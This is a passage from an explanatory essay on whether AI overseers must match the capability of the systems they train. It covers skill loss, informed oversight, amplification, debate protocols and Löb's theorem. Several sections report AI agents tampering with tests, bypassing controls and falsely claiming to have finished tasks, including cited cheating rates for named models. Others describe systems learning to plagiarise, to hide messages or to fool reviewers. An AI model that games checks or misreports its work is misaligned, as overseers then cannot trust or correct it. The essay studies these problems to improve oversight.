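A more basic worry is that developers who hand over the work will lose the ability to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about people who run automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so operators who only watch gradually get worse at the job, and they get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable. But when they do have to step in, something unusual has happened, and they need more skill than the routine work required.

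Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of supervisors would hide the problem, because they had learned the job by doing it and could draw on that experience for years. Their successors would lack that experience. Most senior engineers at AI companies learned to program before AI could write useful code, so their competence today is weak evidence about whether people who start now will become equally good.

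Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this part of the argument in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study connected with Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. They asked the participants to learn Trio and gave them 35 minutes to write two short programs. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the main concepts.

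The 26 people with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and the 26 without it about 65 per cent. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a person most needs when checking AI's code. The people without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

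Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four participants who let it write everything finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

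The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which don't require people to spend time composing questions. But they didn't test agents, or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI but do no better, or even worse, once they have to work without it. It cautions that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody has measured learning in ordinary workplaces.

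### The comparison with compilers

Someone could reply that programmers have always depended on code they don't read. A compiler is a program that translates what they write into instructions for the machine, and hardly anyone looks at those instructions. Most software relies on libraries that its developers have never read. Few programmers today could write the machine's instructions by hand, but nobody thinks them unfit to be responsible for their programs. Perhaps people can stop reading ordinary code too, and concentrate on what a program should do.

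This reply is right that being responsible for a system has never required reading every line of it. But a programmer who uses a compiler has already written down exactly what the program should do, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning according to published rules. A request to an AI agent in ordinary English leaves most of the decisions to the agent, and if nobody reads the code, those decisions may remain unknown.

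People also trust compilers and popular libraries because so many others use them. If a widely used compiler makes a mistake, someone will probably notice, and the correction helps everyone. Its developers can explain how it works. Code that an agent has just written has no other users yet, and there may be no person who understands it.

Finally, unlike a compiler, an AI agent may cheat to pass tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that handed over incomplete work, tampered with tests and bypassed the controls on them. A developer who relies on tests instead of reading the code therefore has to worry that the agent passed the tests without doing the job.

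The comparison works best when developers can state exactly what the code must do and check it with tests the agent can't manipulate. They may be able to do this for a faster version of an existing program, but usually not for a new method of training an AI system, because they also need to know how the resulting system will behave in situations they haven't tested.

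## Why might a trainer need to be as capable as the system it trains?

Developers have to judge what their systems produce even when they can no longer read all of it. According to several arguments, they can't do this properly unless they are as capable as the system. These arguments are based on real needs, but an overseer often needs time, information or a way to intervene, and equal capability guarantees none of these.

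### Keeping pace with the machine

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism can't prevent the damage. He compared this to a car that runs into a wall before the driver can react.

His examples are mostly about missing information. People with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, he noted, but they can't stand up because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because he builds up a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. With earlier sales figures, the owner could have seen that the unsold bottles were losing him money, even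 if he was no cleverer than the factory.

If a machine works too fast for people to check, they can slow it down or make it work in stages. Suppose an AI agent takes one action a second and a person needs a minute to check each one. After an hour, the agent has taken 3,600 actions and the person has checked 60. If the agent waits for approval each time, the person keeps up, but the agent takes an hour to do what it could have done in a minute. Checking only the actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, is much faster. If these are one action in 60, the agent works at about half its full speed. But someone has to know in advance which actions can't be undone, and a series of reversible actions may still add up to something harmful.

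Slowing down doesn't always work. Wiener warned that people might not understand a machine within any given number of years, or even generations. He also discussed machines that would decide when to launch missiles, and a slow machine might be useless for that. Christiano argues in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* that developers can't slow down because others aren't doing so. He guesses that a third of the problem might remain without this competitive pressure, because people would still want the benefits of AI quickly.

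Wiener also argued that people want two incompatible things from a slave or a machine that does a slave's work: intelligence, so that it can help them, and obedience. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master instead of obeying him.

But the Greek had wishes that slavery frustrated. Patients usually do well to depend on doctors who know far more medicine than they do, because most doctors want their patients to recover and other doctors can check their work. So a gap in intelligence is dangerous mainly when the more intelligent party wants something else. In that case slowing down doesn't help much either, because a slave who kept the accounts could mislead his master even if the master had all year to read them.

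### The informed oversight problem

Training by feedback rewards only what the judge can recognise as good work. The judge therefore has to know enough about what the system did to reward the right thing, a difficulty Christiano called the informed oversight problem.

In one of his examples, which William Saunders retells in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a system has to write an original critical analysis using material from a library. The system could copy an obscure essay and change a few words. It would only have to open one book, but a judge who suspected copying might have to search the whole library.

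Suppose the judge gives 6 points to an essay the system writes itself, 9 to a copy they miss, and 0 to a copy they catch. If the judge catches a fraction p of the copies, copying earns 9 × (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 6 whenever p is below one third. A judge who catches one copy in four will therefore train the system to plagiarise.

The judge could punish plagiarism more severely. If they catch one copy in ten, a penalty of more than 21 points removes the incentive to copy. In Saunders's remedy, which also works through the rewards, the judge specifies a set of forbidden actions and sets the rewards so that the system always prefers an action the judge doesn't know to be forbidden.

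Penalising plagiarism does little if the judge rarely detects it. A judge who compares each essay with one book, picked at random from a million, will catch about one copy in a million. The penalty would have to be about 3 million points to deter plagiarism, and the system might write a million plagiarised essays before it first received the penalty.

A more intelligent judge won't necessarily do better. A professor may write far better criticism than a student and still fail to recognise a passage from a book that only the student has read. Similarly, a system may have learned patterns from millions of training examples that its judge never saw.

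jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gives the condition that the judge has to meet. The score must be such a good estimate of the work's true value that the system can't predict where it is wrong. If the system can predict that the judge overrates essays from obscure books, it can earn more by copying them than by writing well.

A judge can fail to meet this condition even if they are smarter than the system. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and the system finds one and shows the judge part of it. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of the judge's solutions won't match the system's, so the judge can't tell whether the part belongs to any complete solution. Or suppose the judge wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages but can't detect such messages. The judge then has to give clean pictures and tampered ones the same score.

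A comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same entry, explains why the Sudoku case is easier to fix. The system can prove its answer is good by revealing the complete solution, so the judge can refuse to reward answers that come without one. There is no short proof that a picture is clean. The system could easily prove that a picture contains a hidden message by revealing the message, but it has no incentive to do so if it is rewarded for clean pictures.

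The judge could also look at how the system arrived at its answer. A record of the books it opened would settle most cases of plagiarism, even if the judge were a clerk who could compare two pages but couldn't write criticism. So being at least as capable as the system is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging it well. But no such record exists for most of what a language model has learned, and researchers can interpret only a small part of the numbers that store it.

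AI systems already exploit weaknesses in how people check them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' results on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. The developers could be sure of catching false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage they don't have on ordinary tasks.

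A cautious judge could reject everything they don't understand. Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. If people always reject such designs, they permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. If they instead build the accelerator to see whether it works, they reward the results they can observe, and a system may learn to produce results that only look good.

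### Amplification

Christiano proposes making the judge stronger whenever the system improves. In his method, amplification, a person can judge the system alone at the start of training, when the person is more capable than the system. Once the system is about as capable as the person, the person judges it with the help of several copies of it. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he hopes this will keep the judge smarter than the system throughout training.

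Suppose a person can check 10 pages of a report for mistakes in the time available. In round one, the person checks many 10-page reports, and the system trains on these judgements until it can check 10 pages about as well as the person. The person then splits a 100-page report equally among ten copies of the system. Each copy writes a short note on its pages, and the person uses the notes to reach a verdict. Together they can check 100 pages, although the system alone can check only 10.

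In round two, the system trains on the team's verdicts on 100-page reports and learns to reach similar verdicts by itself. It can now check ten times as many pages as the person can alone. But with ten copies of the improved system, the person can check 1,000 pages. The team can still check ten times as many pages as the system can by itself, so the next round can begin.

The system is now more capable than the person, but not more capable than the judge that trains it. Amplification therefore uses the principle as a design rule, if we count developers together with their tools. Christiano expects the person to do very little by the end, when copies of the AI do almost all of the judging. The judge might then still be more capable than the system even though no human understood either of them, so amplification doesn't guarantee that developers meet the comprehension requirement.

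Using copies also helps with informed oversight, because they have learned whatever the system learned in training. A copy might recognise the obscure essay, but it would have no information about which books another copy had opened on a particular occasion, so the record would still help the judge.

The method assumes that people can split a task into parts. Suppose a report gives the cost of a bridge as £40 million on page 3 and £60 million on page 87. Each copy sees at most one figure and finds nothing wrong with it. The person will notice the contradiction only if both notes happen to mention the cost. The person could ask every copy to list all the costs, but would first have to suspect a mistake of this kind.

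Amplification also assumes that errors don't accumulate. Suppose the system gets 1 per cent of 10-page sections wrong, its errors are independent, and a single error makes the verdict on the whole report wrong. The team then gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of 100-page reports right. If the system learns to reproduce these verdicts, mistakes included, a team with ten of the new copies will get only about 37 per cent of 1,000-page reports right.

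Now suppose the person catches nine out of ten of the copies' errors. Only one section in 1,000 is still wrong, so the team gets about 99 per cent of 100-page reports right, the same share as the system got right with 10-page reports. The error rate then stays roughly constant from round to round. With a hundred copies instead of ten, the person would have to catch 99 errors out of 100 to keep it constant.

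The copies also have to be trying to help. If training has given the system a wrong aim, all ten copies may conceal the same flaw. Even copies with the right aim may share blind spots, which would make their errors correlated. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem with AI than with human researchers, because AI systems often share training data and weights. They argue that existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.

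### Recognising good work without being able to do it

Many people can recognise a good meal without being able to cook one. If AI safety research is like this, developers could leave much of it to AI and concentrate on checking the results.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) argues that the main obstacle would be the ignorance of the people giving the orders. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because the client has at least hired a real expert, and recognising one takes some expertise. Developers who can't tell expert reasoning from confident nonsense will reward both when they train an AI.

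People in this position often don't notice when they fail, so they can't improve by trial and error. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

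In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) defends OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe that solutions to many mathematical problems are far easier to check than to find, and proofs show that a weak checker can verify some claims by a much stronger party. Leike also points out that spectators can follow games they could never play well, customers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can assess staff in much less time than the staff spend working.

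His figures on academic research are less convincing than they look. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions, but they would have agreed on 62.5 per cent if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, roughly the conference's usual share. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may make the same mistakes.

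Leike's better argument is that if judging alignment research were as hard as doing it, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so research by humans would be in trouble too. This is a good reason to think experts can judge work they couldn't have produced. It doesn't show that non-experts can, and Wentworth's argument is mainly about non-experts.

Wentworth agrees that a lot depends on how easy checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and says he would mostly share Christiano's views on AI if he believed this too. How easy checking is depends on the task, and often on which property of the work someone is checking. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly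 check that it works. An ordinary visitor can't check whether it is secure, though.

| Work | What a non-expert can check | What a non-expert may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku | Whether it follows every rule | Nothing |
| A website | Whether the pages and buttons work | Security holes |
| A food supplement | How they feel after taking it | What it contains |
| A program they must not run | Very little | Malicious code |
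| Evidence that an AI system is safe | Whether it behaved well in the tests | How it will behave when the stakes are high |

Leike is right about the Sudoku and about whether the website works, and Wentworth is right about most of what non-experts may miss. Leike mentions supplements as an exception, since testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment and the market is often full of poor products. He also suggests that if reviewers aren't allowed to run a program, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it. People can plant a hidden flaw in an AI system by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible won't look for such a flaw.

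Training can make work harder to check even if nobody intends to deceive. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier post by Leike, objects that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. Suppose a system's papers contain 100 mistakes and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' feedback removes those 90, the papers will look perfect to the reviewers but still contain 10 mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give this as one reason errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research.

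People who make this argument worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The lack of clear criteria isn't dangerous on its own, because people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define exactly what a bus looks like. But people can also share a mistaken judgement. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without serious harm, but developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

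Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest where safety matters most. But even a trainer as capable as the system might still judge badly there. The physicists who believed in the aether were the leading experts of their time, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors in safety assessments whether people or AI systems do the research.

Wentworth thinks even partial understanding helps, so people who hope to hand alignment research to AI should first learn as much about it as they can. Better tools would help too. He recalls that pilots used to confuse the levers for the flaps and the landing gear until someone put a rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But designing such tools requires knowing which mistakes people are likely to make. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes that developers start with research that experiments or formal methods can check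 and use it to help automate the more conceptual work.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An overseer who correctly identifies a problem must also be able to respond to it. Ashby's law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses. It can look like a proof that a controller must be as intelligent as the thing it controls.

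Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a disturbance leaves the pointer at any one of them. A controller can see the pointer and either leave it alone or turn it halfway round. Turning it moves the pointer from 4, 5, 6 or 7 to 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the controller can always get it to one of those last four positions.

No strategy can produce fewer than four outcomes. With eight disturbances and two responses, the controller has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and the same response to different disturbances leaves the pointer in different positions. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The controller needs eight responses to bring the pointer back to 0 every time.

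Variety here means the number of different possibilities, not intelligence. A genius with two buttons can't reduce the outcomes below four, while a simple mechanism with a sensor and eight settings can return the pointer to 0 every time. An overseer who can only accept or reject an AI system's work may be limited in the same way as the genius. More ways to respond, such as editing the work or restricting the system's permissions, could help the overseer more than greater intelligence would.

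The law also assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes, which isn't always true. A reliable off switch stops a machine whatever it was doing, so one response can deal with all eight disturbances. The overseer may also accept more than one outcome. If positions 0 to 3 are all safe, the controller with two responses already has enough. But stopping a machine isn't always safe. If a pilot switches off a faulty autopilot in flight, someone still has to fly the plane, and that takes many different responses.

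## What does theory prove about a weaker party checking a stronger one?

Ashby's law limits how an overseer can respond to a problem. Computer scientists have worked out how much a weak checker can learn from a much stronger party that may be lying. Most of their results count against the claim that a checker must be as capable as the system it checks.

Factoring is a simple example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. To find two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,633, a person could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 24th attempt. Checking the answer, 89 times 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Cryptographers made RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, by multiplying two large primes. A laptop could check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but nobody has publicly produced one.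 Checking is certainly easy, but nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, although it very likely is.

### Interactive proofs

A person can check a factorisation without help. In an interactive proof, the weaker party (the verifier) questions the stronger one (the prover) and can become convinced of claims it could never have established by itself.

Suppose an examiner who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

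The examiner ends up justifiably confident about something he can't see. He needs only a good memory and a secret source of randomness, because a bluffer who could predict his swaps would pass without seeing any difference. He is never completely certain, but *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) explains that proofs of this type have an explicitly bounded probability of error, which repetition lowers.

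The test shows only that the woman can tell the balls apart. If one had a scratch that the examiner hadn't noticed, she would pass even if both were red. He has to know that the balls are identical apart from color, and he can't learn that by repeating the test.

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a verifier with a reasonable amount of time can check a prover's answers by questioning it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. A reasonable amount here is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One problem in PSPACE is to work out which side can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A verifier that could never work this out alone can still catch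 a prover of unlimited ability that lies about it.

The method turns the question into arithmetic. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of a formula's values over every setting of 20 switches, each either 0 or 1. There are about a million values, and the verifier has time to calculate only one. The prover announces the total, then gives a short formula for how the sum depends on the first switch. The verifier checks that the short formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the total. The verifier then replaces the first switch with a random number, such as 7,341, and asks the prover to justify the short formula's value at that number, which is a sum over only the other 19 switches.

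A prover that lies about the total must also give a wrong short formula, because the correct formula's two values wouldn't add up to the false total. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so the wrong one almost certainly gives a wrong value at a randomly chosen number, and the prover has to keep lying. After 20 rounds, the lie is about a single value of the original formula, which the verifier can calculate.

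All this requires a formula in which numbers can replace yes and no. A person can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but nobody can put 7,341 in place of yes or no in that judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them, and points out that IP = PSPACE is false once a problem can include questions to a black box.

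### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which wins. Training rewards winning, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One example is counting primes. Suppose a system, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. Alice has to split the total between the two halves of the range, and gives 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The opposing system, Bob, points to the upper half, which really has 10. Alice then has to split that half, and the two repeat this until, after about seven splits, the false claim concerns a single number. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits are enough. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total Alice claimed, and test whether the last number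 is prime.

Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited time can use debate to settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. A judge who only checks one system's written answer is limited to problems such as factoring, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Debate also works when the judge's verdicts come from a black box, because it doesn't need a formula for them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of steps the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of steps.

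Real debaters won't play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, and their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can settle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate also assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Debate therefore still needs a party as capable as the system being checked, but that party is a second AI system, and the human judge has a much easier job.

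An honest debater could also need an impossibly long time to play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem properly would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one system writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract whether it had 10 pages or 1,000.

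The drawback is that the system has to write out reasoning that a person with enough time could check in full. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning a person could check can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if a version that another AI could check is short.

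### Arguments with errors nobody can find

The debaters could avoid writing everything out by examining only the part they disagree about, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a serious problem with this approach. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

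They illustrate this with RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. An opponent who could always tell could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. Bob could expose Alice's false total by counting the primes in each half, but here he would have to work out which claim is false, and nobody knows how to do that.

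A judge who checks random steps of a long argument will probably miss a single error. An honest argument of the same length would look almost the same to the judge, because an opponent can always claim that it contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat a debate, since the honest side could explain why the quick test is easier to verify. They had more trouble with questions in physics. To build a misleading argument, a debater asserts a reasonable-sounding claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

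A judge as capable as the debaters wouldn't solve this problem, because the debaters can't find the error either. In another situation that Barnes and Christiano describe, a more capable judge would help. Experts are often right to be confident because they have concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. If they have to justify every step to a layperson, the argument may become so long that nobody can reliably find an error in it. A judge who shares the experts' concepts can follow a much shorter argument. This is a reason to want capable overseers, although it doesn't show that they have to match the system.

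Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to obfuscated arguments by giving the opponent, Bob, an easier task. In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until it reaches a claim small enough for a person to judge. Alice is first rewarded for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate, and after that she can gain only by correctly predicting his errors.

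Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably wrong by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the error among ten smaller parts in the next round, Bob's estimate will be wrong by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error that neither system can find.

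Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend against false claims in this way, on average, with only somewhat more computation than Alice uses. But Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if each split produces few parts.

Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, most of the studies would still support it even if nine of those 40 were wrong. But if an argument needs all of its 60 steps, a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could add up to a 60 per cent chance that the argument fails. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even if they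 are correct. Prover-estimator debate is therefore probably better suited to claims that rest on a lot of separate evidence than to mathematical proofs, which usually need every step.

Stability was also hard to define. An earlier preprint of the paper defined it wrongly, which made the main theorem false. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the error.

Sometimes one prover is enough, even when the answer depends on human judgement. Chen and colleagues begin with an earlier proof that no efficient method works for every problem. If an answer depends on a thousand judgements and any single error would change it, the verifier has to check them all. But if the answer would stay the same with up to 5 per cent of the judgements wrong, the verifier can check 60 at random. This gives a better than 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake if more than 5 per cent are wrong, and if fewer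 are wrong, the answer is correct anyway. Chen and colleagues also prove the harder case, in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

### Checkers who make mistakes

In the theorems about debate, human judgements define what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead considers a person who may make mistakes while reviewing a language model's claim.

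The claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person checks them. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, or rejects it if the allowed rounds run out first.

Someone has to know two numbers beforehand: q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, whatever the model answers, and c, the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each pass divides it by that bound. A person who accepts only when the evidence reaches 20 will accept a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time.

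For example, a quick random test can check whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. It catches a wrong result at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the person performs the test correctly 95 per cent of the time, a wrong result passes one test with a probability of at most 52.5 per cent, and five in a row with a probability of at most about 4 per cent. But more tests also give a correct result more chances to fail. If the model responds adequately 99 per cent of the time, a correct result is only guaranteed to pass all five tests at least about 74 per cent of the time, or (0.99 × 0.95)⁵.

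The method works badly when a single check is unlikely to expose a false claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means it must meet 20 requirements, such as keeping a speaker's two sessions from overlapping. If the schedule breaks just one, it will still pass a check of a randomly chosen requirement 95 per cent of the time. Even an organiser who never made mistakes would need 59 passes in a row to reach the threshold, so checking all 20 requirements once would be much quicker.

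Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also compare five quick tests of a multiplication with redoing the whole multiplication. In their example, only the five tests keep both kinds of error within the chosen limits. But this result depends on their assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If redoing the multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it stays within the limits too. Their simulations used language models instead of people, so the simulations don't show how reliably people would perform such checks.

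### Precise questions and the 722 manuscripts

All these methods need a precise statement of what the verifier is checking. Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical definition. Debate can rely on human judgement, but only for questions that people would answer correctly if they could consider every part. The organiser knows how likely a check is to expose a conflict because a complete list of requirements defines a conflict. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for an AI system to be safe.

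Mathematics meets this condition better than almost any other field. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm a proof without being able to find one, so the checker doesn't need to be as capable as the model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check one of their own theorems about debate.

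About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People had to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

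These 17 manuscripts make up just over 2 per cent of the total, but that count covers only problems that someone had found within about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, and that major results usually take months or years to review.

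Lean also can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians think it means. If someone translates a famous conjecture into Lean and accidentally adds an assumption, Lean may correctly verify a proof of a much easier theorem. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original, which takes expertise in the subject but not the ability to find the proof.

A correct proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a manuscript had a sound Lean proof, it would meet the oversight requirement but not the comprehension requirement. Lee also asked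 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its answer described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof, we can't tell from that answer whether the manuscript or GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong.

### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

One theoretical result seems to support the idea that builders must be superior to what they build. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised builder that acts only when it can prove the action serves its goal. They wanted this builder to be able to build a successor of the same design, which could build another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

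The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any formal system of reasoning that can handle ordinary arithmetic. To show in advance that its own proof of P would be reliable, such a system must prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true". Löb showed that it can prove this statement only if it can already prove P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If the system can prove S, then P is true". Suppose the system could prove S. It could then also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it could prove P. We assumed that the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so P would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, then P is true. This is what S states, so the system can prove S and therefore, by the steps above,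 P.

No consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

Now suppose the builder is considering a successor that also acts only on proofs and uses the same proof system. The builder can't examine every future action, partly because the successor is meant to find actions the builder hasn't thought of. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will prove each one safe before acting. But for that argument to work, the builder has to prove, within the system they share, that an action is safe if the system proves it safe. If it could do this for every possible action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

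The argument does work if the successor reasons in a weaker system. Suppose the builder uses ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that everything ordinary arithmetic proves is true. It can approve a successor that uses only ordinary arithmetic, but that successor can't approve another one like itself. A builder with a hundred such assumptions, each added on top of the last, could have a hundred generations of successors, each with a weaker logic than the one before.

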